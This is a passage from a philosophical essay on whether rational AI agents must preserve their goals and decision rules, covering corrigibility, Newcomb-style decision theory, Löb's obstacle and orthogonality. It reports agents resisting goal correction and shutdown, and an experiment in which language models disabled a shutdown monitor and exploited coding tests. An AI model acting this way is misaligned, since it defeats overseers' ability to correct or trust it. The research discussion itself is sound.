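The ignorant agent makes a factual mistake, which we could correct by telling it what switching does. That wouldn't correct the hedonistic agent, which may already know that switching will leave it with ten paperclips. It differs from the realistic agent in what it counts as success. A defender of goal preservation might say that the agent's real goal was always a high score, which it has kept. But then the rule allows the agent to give up paperclips as soon as it can, which is the kind of change Omohundro's argument was supposed to rule out.

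### When small mistakes grow

The realistic agent never chooses a worse action when a better one is available. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if it sometimes does. Their agent may pick an option whose expected value, counting discounted future utility, falls short of the best by up to ε. Because a loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, an agent with this tolerance may install a policy that will do much more damage later. If a perfect score is 1 at each step, the most it can expect to lose from step t onwards is

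min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, a perfect future is worth 10. The agent can lose at most 0.1 at the first step, about 0.8 by step 21, about 6.8 by step 41, and all 10 from step 45 on.

Errors in an agent's knowledge do not compound like this. If an agent always chooses what is best by its own utility function, but that function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step, it can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and γ is again 0.9. The limit is the same at step 45 as at step 1, because the agent protects its slightly wrong goal as carefully as it would protect the right one. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for agents that have inaccurate beliefs about the world or discount the future too steeply. All these figures are worst cases, so an agent prone to small mistakes would not necessarily do so badly.

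The growing loss would alarm anyone who had built the agent to work for a long time. But because the agent discounts the distant future, the loss never exceeds ε by the agent's original standard. An agent can therefore come to pursue entirely different goals while having been almost perfectly rational by that standard.

### Goals picked at random

Even if not all agents preserve their goals, most may. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to investigate whether a wide range of ends share common means, such as self-preservation and the preservation of desires, by considering agents whose intrinsic desires are picked at random.

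A small example shows how an agent with random desires could benefit from preserving them. Suppose an agent will have to choose between two outcomes tomorrow, and the value it places on each is a random number between 0 and 1. If it keeps its desires, it will choose the outcome it now values more, which is worth 2/3 on average. If it replaces them with other random desires, it is equally likely to choose either outcome, and the average is 1/2. With ten outcomes, the average is about 0.91 if it keeps its desires and still 1/2 if it replaces them. Agents with more options therefore lose more on average by replacing their desires, and no agent in the example can expect to gain by doing so.

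This changes if the agent also cares how the outcome comes about. Suppose it places separate random values on getting an outcome with its old desires and on getting the same outcome with new ones. With two outcomes, keeping its desires is still better on average, with an expected value of 2/3 compared with 1/2 for replacing them. But in 7 out of 24 cases (about 29%), the agent would expect to do better by replacing them. On these assumptions, it is reasonable to predict that an agent will preserve its desires when we know nothing else about it. But preservation can't be a norm for every agent, since more than a quarter would act against their own desires by following it. Developers also don't pick goals at random, so we can infer little about real systems from this figure.

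### Dropping a goal before it comes due

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject even the claim that an ordinary rational agent tends to preserve its goals because doing so helps it achieve them. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, since their argument is supposed to work whatever an agent's ends are.

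Suppose that on Monday the paperclip machine has the goal of making paperclips on Tuesday. It deletes this goal on Monday night and makes nothing the next day. On Tuesday it isn't neglecting the means to any of its goals, because making paperclips is no longer one of them. On Monday it had no goal that it failed to achieve that day. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has. Their claim is about what rationality requires. They don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and they can accept that an agent usually achieves more of a goal by keeping it.

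The common "wide-scope" interpretation of the requirement to take the means to one's ends seems to support them. On this interpretation, rationality forbids the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that someone in this position can comply by intending the means, dropping the end or dropping the belief. For example, someone who gives up on becoming a doctor no longer has to study medicine. Dropping the belief seems less rational than the other two options, but the requirement permits all three.

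The obvious reply is that the machine acts irrationally on Monday night, when it still has its goal and knows that deleting that goal will mean no paperclips on Tuesday. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it. If the machine had sold all its wire that night, we would call that irrational without needing to know what happened on Tuesday.

Southan and colleagues treat selling the wire and deleting the goal differently because they regard the goal as a special kind of means. If the machine sells the wire, it will fail on Tuesday at something it is still trying to do, whereas if it deletes the goal, it will have nothing left to fail at. But this difference appears only on Tuesday. Instrumental rationality depends on whether the machine takes the necessary means while it has the end, not on whether it succeeds, because luck can make someone fail after taking every sensible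 step or succeed after doing nothing. On Monday night the machine still has the end, and selling the wire and deleting the goal both lead to no paperclips.

How far this reply succeeds depends on what kind of goal the machine has. Someone who plans to watch a film tomorrow usually wants to see it only if she still feels like it, so taking a pill tonight that removed the wish would not frustrate her plan. A father who wants his daughter to be safe tomorrow wants this whether or not he still cares by then. Taking a pill that made him stop caring, and stop looking after her, would work against what he wants tonight. The timing problem is a good objection if the machine's goals are like the plan to watch a film, but not if they are like the father's.

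The realistic value function treats every goal as the second kind, because it scores what happens on Tuesday by the goal the agent has on Monday, whether or not the agent still has that goal on Tuesday. This is probably the right model for a system built to bring about a lasting result. But it rests on an assumption about the system's goals that doesn't follow from the principle that agents should take the means to their ends.

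### Goals that accept updates

Developers have good reasons not to build a purely realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent's initial utility function is wrong, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because that scores higher under its current function. It may also stop exploring its environment, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

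*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows how to construct a goal that makes an agent corrigible, meaning that it has no incentive to avoid changes to its goal that people send through designated channels. In one example, an agent wants to reach a target square on a grid. The direct path crosses a square that may trigger a shutdown request, but the agent can take a detour to press a button that disables these requests. If developers only forbid the agent to refuse a request, it has a reason to press the button, and if they reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to trigger requests on purpose.

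The transformation first lets the agent refuse updates without losing reward, so it no longer needs to put effort into preventing them. It then gives the agent a new reward for each action, equal to what the action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ if the agent actually accepts them. Finally, it makes the agent consider only the reward for its present choice, so the agent has no future rewards to protect. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 2, the direct path carries a 50% chance of a shutdown request, and δ is 0.1.

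| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight there and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first and accept updates | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by going straight to the target and refusing to shut down. Under the new goal, it takes the same path but shuts down if asked. It can still plan, because the original goal's long-term values determine the rewards.

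Hudson proves that the transformation works for any original goal that doesn't value the agent's goals for their own sake, and that the new agent does as well as the original one until someone requests an update. The second result assumes, roughly, that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. The method also requires other ways of interfering with updates to have at least some downside for the agent, which would otherwise have no reason to avoid them. The new goal doesn't make the agent change its goal on its own initiative, because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect. Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents, which raises the separate question of when an agent can trust its successors.

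In Hudson's grid experiment with the shutdown button, agents trained on the new goal usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to. When the models knew they could disable the monitor and their goal was simply to pass, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time. They still exploited the tests in about nine cases out of ten, as expected, since the transformation changes only how the models respond to shutdown. Because Hudson put the goal in the prompt, the result shows that models can follow such a goal when given it, but it is weaker evidence that training could instill it.

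### Is keeping a goal part of having one?

A defender of goal preservation could drop the argument about means and claim instead that keeping a goal is part of having one. If someone says she is determined to write a novel, then cheerfully takes a pill that removes the ambition, we may doubt that she was ever determined. Korsgaard's distinction between willing and wishing suggests something similar, because a commitment that one can cancel at any time for no reason hardly seems to be a commitment. If keeping a goal is part of having one, preservation would be a constitutive norm, at least for agents that can change their goals.

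On a strict version of the claim, anyone who drops a goal never really had it. This version fails the error test because it makes the rule impossible to break. It also wrongly implies that people who pursue a career for twenty years and then decide it isn't worth it never really had that goal.

A looser version requires only that goals last for a while. If the paperclip machine's objective changed every second, it could not guide the machine's actions, and there would be no point in calling it a goal. But a machine that made paperclips for ten hours and then switched to thumbtacks did have the goal of making paperclips. As with coherence, this gives us a threshold for being an agent, but no reason to think that agents further above it are better as agents.

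On the most promising version, part of having a goal for the future is using it to judge one's present options, including the option of changing one's goals. This explains why the father shouldn't take the pill. It also gives us a reason to say that the hedonistic machine's goal was always to score highly rather than to make paperclips. If an agent had an unconditional goal for the future but ignored it when deciding whether to change its goals, it would be making an arbitrary exception, much like Leffler's creature that takes the means to its ends except on Tuesdays at 2 a.m.

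But this version requires agents to protect what their goals are about, and keeping the goal is only one way to do that. It requires the paperclip machine to accept the wire supplier's offer and change its goal, and it gives Hudson's agent no reason to resist an update. Its authority comes entirely from the requirement to take the means to one's ends, so a constitutivist who has already established that requirement gains no further norm from goal preservation.

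Judging options by the current goal also rules out fewer actions than strict preservation does. If the scheduling agent's goal were to have different contents in its goal file every Monday, a strict rule would stop it from pursuing that goal. An agent that judges its options by its current goal should overwrite the file on the first Monday, ideally with a goal that will lead it to overwrite the file again a week later.

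## Decision rules that an agent would keep after examining them

An agent can change how it makes decisions while keeping its goal, as the scheduling agent would if it switched to planning the whole week at once. Reflective stability requires that an agent would choose to keep its way of deciding after examining it. Agents that follow causal decision theory, the standard philosophical theory of rational choice, can fail this requirement when they expect to meet someone who can predict them. Some very bad decision rules meet the requirement, and the proofs that better rules meet it rest on strong assumptions. Stability therefore looks more like an ideal for certain agents than a norm for all of them.

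### A rule that picks itself

Suppose an agent will face problems from some class C, and can first choose which decision rule to use for them. It has to make this choice with the rule it already has, which we can call r. Let F(r) be the set of rules that come out best when an agent using r compares all the available ones. Then r is stable over C if

r ∈ F(r),

meaning that an agent using r could pick r again. Mathematicians would call r a fixed point, because putting it into the comparison can return the same rule.

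The definition depends on which alternatives the agent has. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. They add that a claim of trust makes sense only relative to a set of possible modifications. An agent might be stable when its only alternative is to choose at random, but stop being stable when it learns of a cleverer rule.

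An agent's decision rule can also be unstable while its goals stay the same. Causal decision theory recommends the action whose effects are best. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a selfish agent that follows this rule and is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and both would get 2 points instead of 1. After the copying, it would refuse to make the same change, because the change could no longer affect the copy, and defecting brings one more point whatever the copy does. The agent wants points just as much at both times, so the proofs that an agent keeps its utility function don't rule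 out this instability.

### A million dollars in a closed box

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already filled the boxes and can no longer change what is in them.

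An agent that follows causal decision theory (a causal agent, for short) takes both boxes. Let p be its probability that box B is full. Its choice can't affect p, so whatever the value of p, it expects $1,000,000 × p from taking one box and $1,000 more from taking both. But the calculation changes if the agent reviews its decision rule before the predictor has examined it, because the rule will then help to cause the prediction.

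| When the agent reviews its rule | Expected winnings from a rule of taking only box B | Expected winnings from a rule of taking both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| After the prediction | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

Before the prediction, the causal agent expects to gain $979,000 by rewriting itself to take one box, so causal decision theory is not stable over any class of problems that includes this one.

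The predictor doesn't have to be nearly that accurate. If she is right with probability a, the rule of taking one box does better on average whenever 1,000,000a is more than 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000, which holds for any a above 0.5005. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could be in this position with its own programmers, who know how it works and might predict its choices correctly nine times in ten.

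The rewrite only partly solves the problem, because the new rule keeps part of the old one. Suppose the predictor copies the agent's code on Monday, the agent gets its first chance to rewrite itself on Tuesday, and the predictor fills the boxes on Wednesday after using Monday's code to predict what the agent will do. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can change Monday's code, so a causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as already settled. It will adopt a rule of taking one box from any predictor who reads its code from Tuesday onwards, but it will still take both from this one. The predictor can work this out too, so it leaves box B empty.

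According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal agent that can rewrite itself at time t will generally commit itself to doing whatever has the best effects as judged from t. They use a blackmail case to show how expensive this could be. A researcher has an old copy of a trading agent's code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Rewriting itself to refuse would benefit the agent if the researcher could foresee the rewrite from the old code. But the causal agent thinks that its present choice doesn't affect what the old code implies, and that paying will be cheaper if the virus is released. Depending on how it models the situation, it might give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

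The new rule is stable, though, because an agent following it judges everything, including any further rewrite, by the effects as they looked at time t, and no other rule is better by that standard. An unstable agent can therefore become stable in one step and still lose to anyone with an old copy of its code.

### Deciding for everyone who runs the same calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a rule that would take one box no matter when the prediction was made. They think an agent is related to a good predictor's model of it much as two calculators doing the same sum are related: they give the same answer, although neither affects the other. An agent that follows functional decision theory asks which output of its decision procedure would be best, and assumes that accurate models of the procedure would have the same output. In Newcomb's problem,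 it assumes a 99% chance that box B is full if it takes one box, and a 99% chance that box B is empty if it takes two. It expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking two, both before and after the prediction, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. But it goes wrong when the evidence has nothing to do with prediction. If smoking were harmless, but a lesion caused both cancer and a love of smoking, an evidential agent would give up smoking to avoid bad news about its health, although quitting wouldn't protect it. A functional agent would smoke, since the lesion doesn't contain a model of anyone's reasoning.

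Evidential agents are unstable too. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift if it will pay her $1,000 in the city. She can tell with 99% accuracy whether it is lying. Once in the city, neither a causal nor an evidential agent has any reason to pay. Both know this in the desert and can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave them there. Either would gladly commit itself in advance to paying. A functional agent pays, so it usually gets the lift.

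Yudkowsky and Soares infer from cases like these that functional decision theory is the better account of rational choice. One of their reasons is that the correct theory should "endorse its own use", which causal decision theory does not. They also think a theory whose followers reliably end up poorer is unlikely to be the correct account of how to get what one wants.

In defense of causal decision theory, James Joyce argues that the predictor rewards irrational people. Someone who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 did as well as she could with the boxes in front of her, because she would have got nothing if she had taken only one. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce and Simon Burgess also accept that a rational agent may bind itself in advance to do something that it would be irrational to choose later.

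Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be rigged. A predictor could pay a million dollars to everyone who always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, and this would not make the alphabetical rule rational. But Newcomb's predictor, they say, pays for the choice she expects, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone could get the million by predictably taking one box. This distinguishes her from Leffler's demon, who punished creatures for the rule they followed. The distinction doesn't fully answer Joyce, who can grant that predictable one-boxers get more money and still hold that, once the boxes are filled, taking both is the better choice. Joyce is judging each act by its consequences, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are judging a rule by the consequences of having it.

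Functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would follow if its decision procedure had given a different output. But a procedure that outputs "one box" on a given input could no more have output "two boxes" than a sum could have had a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they call this the main drawback of their theory at present. They regard the problem as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. Until somebody solves it, though, we can't fully specify the rule whose stability we want to assess.

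A constitutivist might still object to the causal agent. On Tuesday it would pay to stop itself from making a choice on Wednesday that it will then consider correct, even though its goal hasn't changed. If Korsgaard is right that action requires a unified agent, this conflict looks like a partial failure of unity. But Joyce and Burgess would say that the agent's circumstances have changed, because on Tuesday it could still influence the prediction.

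### A proof of stability, and what it leaves out

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is closely related to functional decision theory. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, most agents would refuse, since paying can only lose them money. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying was worth an average of $45 before the toss.

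Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If a robot would rewire itself to turn left, for example, it could simply turn left. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, so the two policies are equally good. Demski and colleagues say that any theorem of this kind needs some such assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for being stable.

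They don't find the result very satisfying. An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start has already made every decision, so it has no later self to trust. Real agents can't plan for everything and have to leave some decisions to a later self that will know more. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore proposed that a theory of stability should allow for agents that can predict what kind of reasoning their successors will use, but not what those successors will do.

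### The successor that uses the same proofs

Trusting a successor's reasoning is surprisingly difficult for an agent that acts only on proofs. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules of proof that is strong enough for arithmetic. Löb's theorem, from 1955, concerns what T can prove about its own reliability:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". Gödel showed how to construct such self-referential sentences. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

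1. We reason inside T, and assume for the moment that T proves S. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves S. S, together with the fact that T proves S, implies φ, so T proves φ.
2. By our supposition, φ follows. We have therefore shown inside T that if T proves S, then φ.
3. But that is what S says, so T has proved S.
4. T can check that it has proved S, and step 2 then gives φ.

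So T can vouch for its proof of a particular statement only if it can prove the statement anyway.

Now suppose that the scheduling agent adopts a schedule only after proving in T that it is safe, meaning that it leaves at most 30 idle hours a week. The office offers to replace the agent with a faster one that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The old agent can read the new one's code and prove that it will adopt a schedule only if T proves the schedule safe. But to approve the replacement, the old agent must prove that the schedules will actually be safe, so it needs to prove "if T proves that this schedule is safe, then it is safe" for every schedule the new agent might adopt. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for schedules that T also proves safe. If T proved it for all possible schedules, T would prove every one of them safe, including those that leave the whole week idle.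 The old agent could instead check each schedule itself, but that would defeat the purpose of having a faster successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. They called agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling" agents, because the same design repeats like a tile. An agent can avoid the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor. If T₂ consists of T₁ plus the assumption that everything T₁ proves is true, an agent using T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁. But that successor can approve only an agent with an even weaker system, so an agent that starts with ten such levels gets at most ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

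Limits on computing power don't seem to remove the obstacle either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

### Trusting one's later judgement

Whenever people learn something, they replace themselves with better-informed successors, without requiring a proof first. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for the study of how an agent can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself. The most promising work uses probability instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although this alone doesn't show that probabilistic agents trust their successors.

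*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) goes further by describing a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted and revises them as it continues to calculate. We can treat its probabilities as prices for bets. An agent that can't work out every consequence of what it knows can't be expected to avoid every Dutch book, so a logical inductor only has to avoid losing without limit to traders whose strategies are reasonably easy to compute.

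Such a reasoner comes to trust its own future beliefs, like someone who assumes that if she changes her mind, she will have had a good reason. Suppose it currently considers a conjecture unlikely. Conditional on later assigning it more than 95%, the reasoner's probability for the conjecture is still at least about 95%.

A reasoner should not defer completely to its future beliefs, because some sentences refer to those beliefs. One example is "my future self will assign this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so a reasoner that knows the exact figure should assign the sentence a probability near 0. The logical inductor does this. But when it learns only that the figure will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the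 theorem gives the reasoner access to its future beliefs only with limited precision. This seems a minor drawback, since it avoids the paradox. A more important limitation is that the guarantee describes the reasoner's long-run behavior, and its early beliefs can be almost anything.

Trusting one's later beliefs is also not enough for trusting one's later decisions. Demski and colleagues point out that updateless agents act on commitments they would have made at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs are at their worst. They have a separate theorem for an updateless agent that makes one decision at a time and knows that its later self will use the same rule, but not what that self will choose. This agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that each modification can change only one later choice and that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if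 it knew what the choice would be. They compare the second condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes that condition. An error in the estimate carries over to the result without growing, but the agent may keep some reason to modify itself unless the errors shrink to zero as it learns.

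### Checking an update

All these results concern agents that follow a known rule. An agent that examined itself thoroughly would also have to judge unfamiliar rules, and Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic procedure can do this perfectly. They consider a gate, a program that takes the present agent and a proposed replacement as input, always finishes, and accepts or rejects the update. A perfect gate would accept every improvement and nothing else.

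The proof constructs a replacement that the gate must judge wrongly. Suppose an agent succeeds if it prints 1, and the present agent prints 0. The replacement runs the gate on itself, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate has either accepted an update that was no improvement or rejected one that was. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide in general what other programs will do. They extend the argument to a procedure that only has to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, and to gates that make random choices and err at most a third of the time. Their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, but that is no reason to think a person would always be right.

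A gate can avoid bad updates by accepting only those that come with a proof that they are improvements, but it will then reject infinitely many real improvements, because a program could list all the provable ones but not all the real ones. A gate that rejects every update also avoids bad ones, but its agent will keep its present rule forever.

The guarantees return if the gate gives each candidate a fixed amount of time and considers a limited number of proposals. The trick replacement then fails because running the gate takes it past the time limit. But the gate now measures only what an agent can do within that limit. Suppose an agent can solve ten problems, but all too slowly to finish within the limit. Each update makes it fast at one problem and unable to solve another. The gate works as intended, and the agent approves every update because its measured score rises. After five updates,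 that score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of problems the agent can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five.

These are worst-case results, and an agent might still correctly judge most of the updates it meets. But they mean that an agent that has stopped changing can't always tell whether it has found the best rule or has only failed to recognise a better one.

### Stable for the wrong reasons

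The agent that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet will pick its own rule if we offer it four rules called "alphabetical", "causal", "evidential" and "functional". Its rule is therefore stable, although it is a terrible way to make decisions and would lose its stability if we renamed it "the simple rule". The causal agent's rewritten rule is also stable, and so is functional decision theory in Newcomb's problem. But if the predictor has an old copy of the code, functional decision theory recommends taking one box and the rewritten rule recommends taking both, so we can't choose among these rules by stability alone.

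Whether a rule is stable also depends on the class of problems. Causal decision theory is stable for an agent that never meets anyone who can predict it. For any rule that judges alternatives by their results, we can imagine someone who pays a million dollars to everyone who abandons it, so no such rule is stable over all problems. We could require stability only over fair problems, as Demski and colleagues do. But someone who agrees with Joyce that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality may want to exclude Newcomb's problem too, and would then have no evidence that causal decision theory is unstable. Similarly, how much the coherence axioms excluded depended on which outcomes we counted as different.

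The scope test has another problem. A thermostat never chooses to replace its rule, because it can't compare the rule with anything. Stability becomes trivial if we count the thermostat as stable, but if we count only agents that can examine their rules, the norm doesn't apply to a lot of software that pursues goals.

### Leaks in the roof

Stability may still be a constitutive norm even though nobody has described a realistic agent that fully trusts its successors for good reasons. Keeping out the weather is the right standard for houses, although no house does it completely. The error test requires that agents be able to fall short of a constitutive norm, and the causal agent falls short of stability while still being recognisable as an agent.

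A house that keeps out more of the weather is a better house, but an agent doesn't become a better agent by refusing every update. We could try to repair the norm by asking for stability that results from careful examination. But the examination is worth doing because the agent may find a rule that serves its goals better. A causal agent that expects to meet a predictor has a reason to rewrite itself because it wants the million dollars, and it would have that reason even if the new rule were unstable and it had to rewrite itself again next week. As with goal preservation, the norm gets its authority from the requirement to take the means to one's ends, and an agent that satisfies that requirement has no further reason to be stable.

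On this view, a stable rule is one an agent would end up with if it kept replacing its rule whenever it found a better one. Stability is a useful ideal for theorists because it exposes an oddity in causal decision theory and shows what a theory of self-trust has to explain. This leaves open whether reflection would also favour some final goals over others.

People who build AI systems have reason to want stable safeguards, because a safeguard is of little use if the system would remove it. Demski and colleagues therefore want to know which safety properties would survive self-modification. But builders may also need to correct a system whose rule turns out to be bad. If the scheduling agent had adopted the alphabetical rule, for example, the office would want to correct it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that a self-modifying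 system is safe only if it stays able to learn from such corrections.

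## Whether coherence implies any particular final goal

An agent that kept examining itself might revise its goals as well as its decision rule. Philosophers disagree about whether it would have to want anything in particular once it found nothing more to object to. Bostrom and Street think it could want almost anything. Michael Smith and Steve Petersen argue that coherence would lead it to care about other agents, and Korsgaard reaches the same conclusion from a richer account of agency. The three formal norms exclude very few goals. The arguments that derive stronger constraints from agency all need a premise about other agents that the formal norms don't supply.

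### Turning every preference round

If the scheduling agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they still do when we reverse every preference. A transitive ranking is still transitive when reversed, and a gamble that was exactly as good as half attendance still is. If the old utility function was u, the new one is −u. The axioms therefore can't permit a goal and rule out its opposite. They also can't require one outcome to be ranked above another, since they would still hold if we swapped the outcomes' names. If we allow ties, there are 13 ways to rank full, half and no attendance, and the axioms permit all of them.

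This covers only what an agent prefers at one time. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns capable agents, and holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Taken literally, the thesis is false, so Armstrong defends a restricted version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. An agent that wants to be much less efficient may start out intelligent but won't stay that way, and no agent could use a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex. He allows impossible goals. For example, an agent could try to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realise that it had to show classical logic to be inconsistent,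 which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

His simplest argument concerns an "oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if we took some action. Suppose an oracle tells us that three schedules would leave 20, 30 and 45 idle hours. A short program can pick the schedule with the fewest idle hours, and changing one word makes it pick the one with the most. If we could build a superintelligent oracle, we could therefore build a superintelligent agent with any goal that we can check against the oracle's predictions. Someone who denies this has to explain why the predictions would become inaccurate or unavailable when the program's goal changed.

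Armstrong also considers the claim that every superintelligence people design will end up with one of a few goals, whatever its designers intended. For this to be true, nearly all designers with other goals would have to fail, even if they suspected the problem and tried to prevent it. He quotes a commentator who asks how well a chess computer would have to play before it started feeding the hungry. His arguments are about which agents are possible, and he admits that they don't prove the thesis for machines we could build. We also can't infer from them which goals are likely, since designers will aim at a small part of the range of possible goals and may miss it.

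### Caligula and Hortense

Street would not call such machines irrational, though a critic of Bostrom could do so while accepting that they are possible. *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (Samuel 2023) explains that, on Street's Humean constructivism, every agent is a particular agent whose values have a history in evolution and society. The norms built into valuing require those values to be consistent but don't supply their content. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had earlier objected to Korsgaard that a Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. On Street's view, this Caligula makes no mistake in pursuing his values if they are coherent and he has his facts right. The rest of us have strong reason to stop him, but we can't show that he has overlooked a reason of his own.

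Derek Parfit tried to show that some final goals are irrational even for someone with no false beliefs. He imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone. Street imagined the life of such a person, whom she calls Hortense, in more detail. Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, takes up her example. (He is not the Petersen who proved the theorems about money pumps.)

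Suppose Hortense needs an operation, and the clinic charges $200 for an anaesthetic and $80 for cancelling on the day. On Monday she books the operation for Tuesday without an anaesthetic, because she wants to save the $200 and doesn't care about the pain. On Tuesday she is horrified and cancels. On Wednesday she makes the same booking for the following Tuesday. After five weeks she has spent $400 on cancellations and still needs the operation. Street describes her as at war with herself. If she foresees the cancellation, she may hire thugs to carry her to the clinic, but on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plan and try to escape.

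However, Hortense could book the anaesthetic, as Street also mentions. She would then pay $200 once and have no further trouble, while still not caring about future Tuesdays. So coherence gives her a reason not to plan on something she knows she will refuse to do, but it doesn't require her to drop the indifference. Street also describes a creature who feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it at the time, so its indifference to future Tuesdays is perfectly coherent.

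Michael Smith once hoped that reasoning would make everyone's desires converge. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he held that something is desirable only if everyone whose desires were immune to rational criticism would want it. But people can have coherent desires and still want very different things, so he had to add agreement as a separate requirement and then argue that people would in fact agree. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that this approach does not work, and he now looks for shared desires in the nature of agency instead.

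### What an ideal agent would want

Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, explains the problem with a man who tortures a baby just for fun. The man knows exactly what he is doing and wants nothing else as much. On Hume's view, we can't rationally criticise his desire, because desires don't represent the world and so can't be mistaken. If he held back, we might even have to criticise him for failing to take the means to what he wants. Smith accepts much of Hume's psychology, including the idea that actions come from final desires together with beliefs about how to satisfy them. He tries to show that a good agent would have some further final desires. His argument, which he developed over several papers, goes roughly like this:

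1. An agent is something with the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy its desires in it.
2. An ideal agent has these capacities to the full and exercises them reliably, whatever it happens to want.
3. The two capacities can conflict. For example, an agent that wants to believe that its meetings are going well, whatever the truth, could satisfy this desire by tampering with its own attendance records. So an ideal agent must also have a final desire not to interfere with its own capacities.
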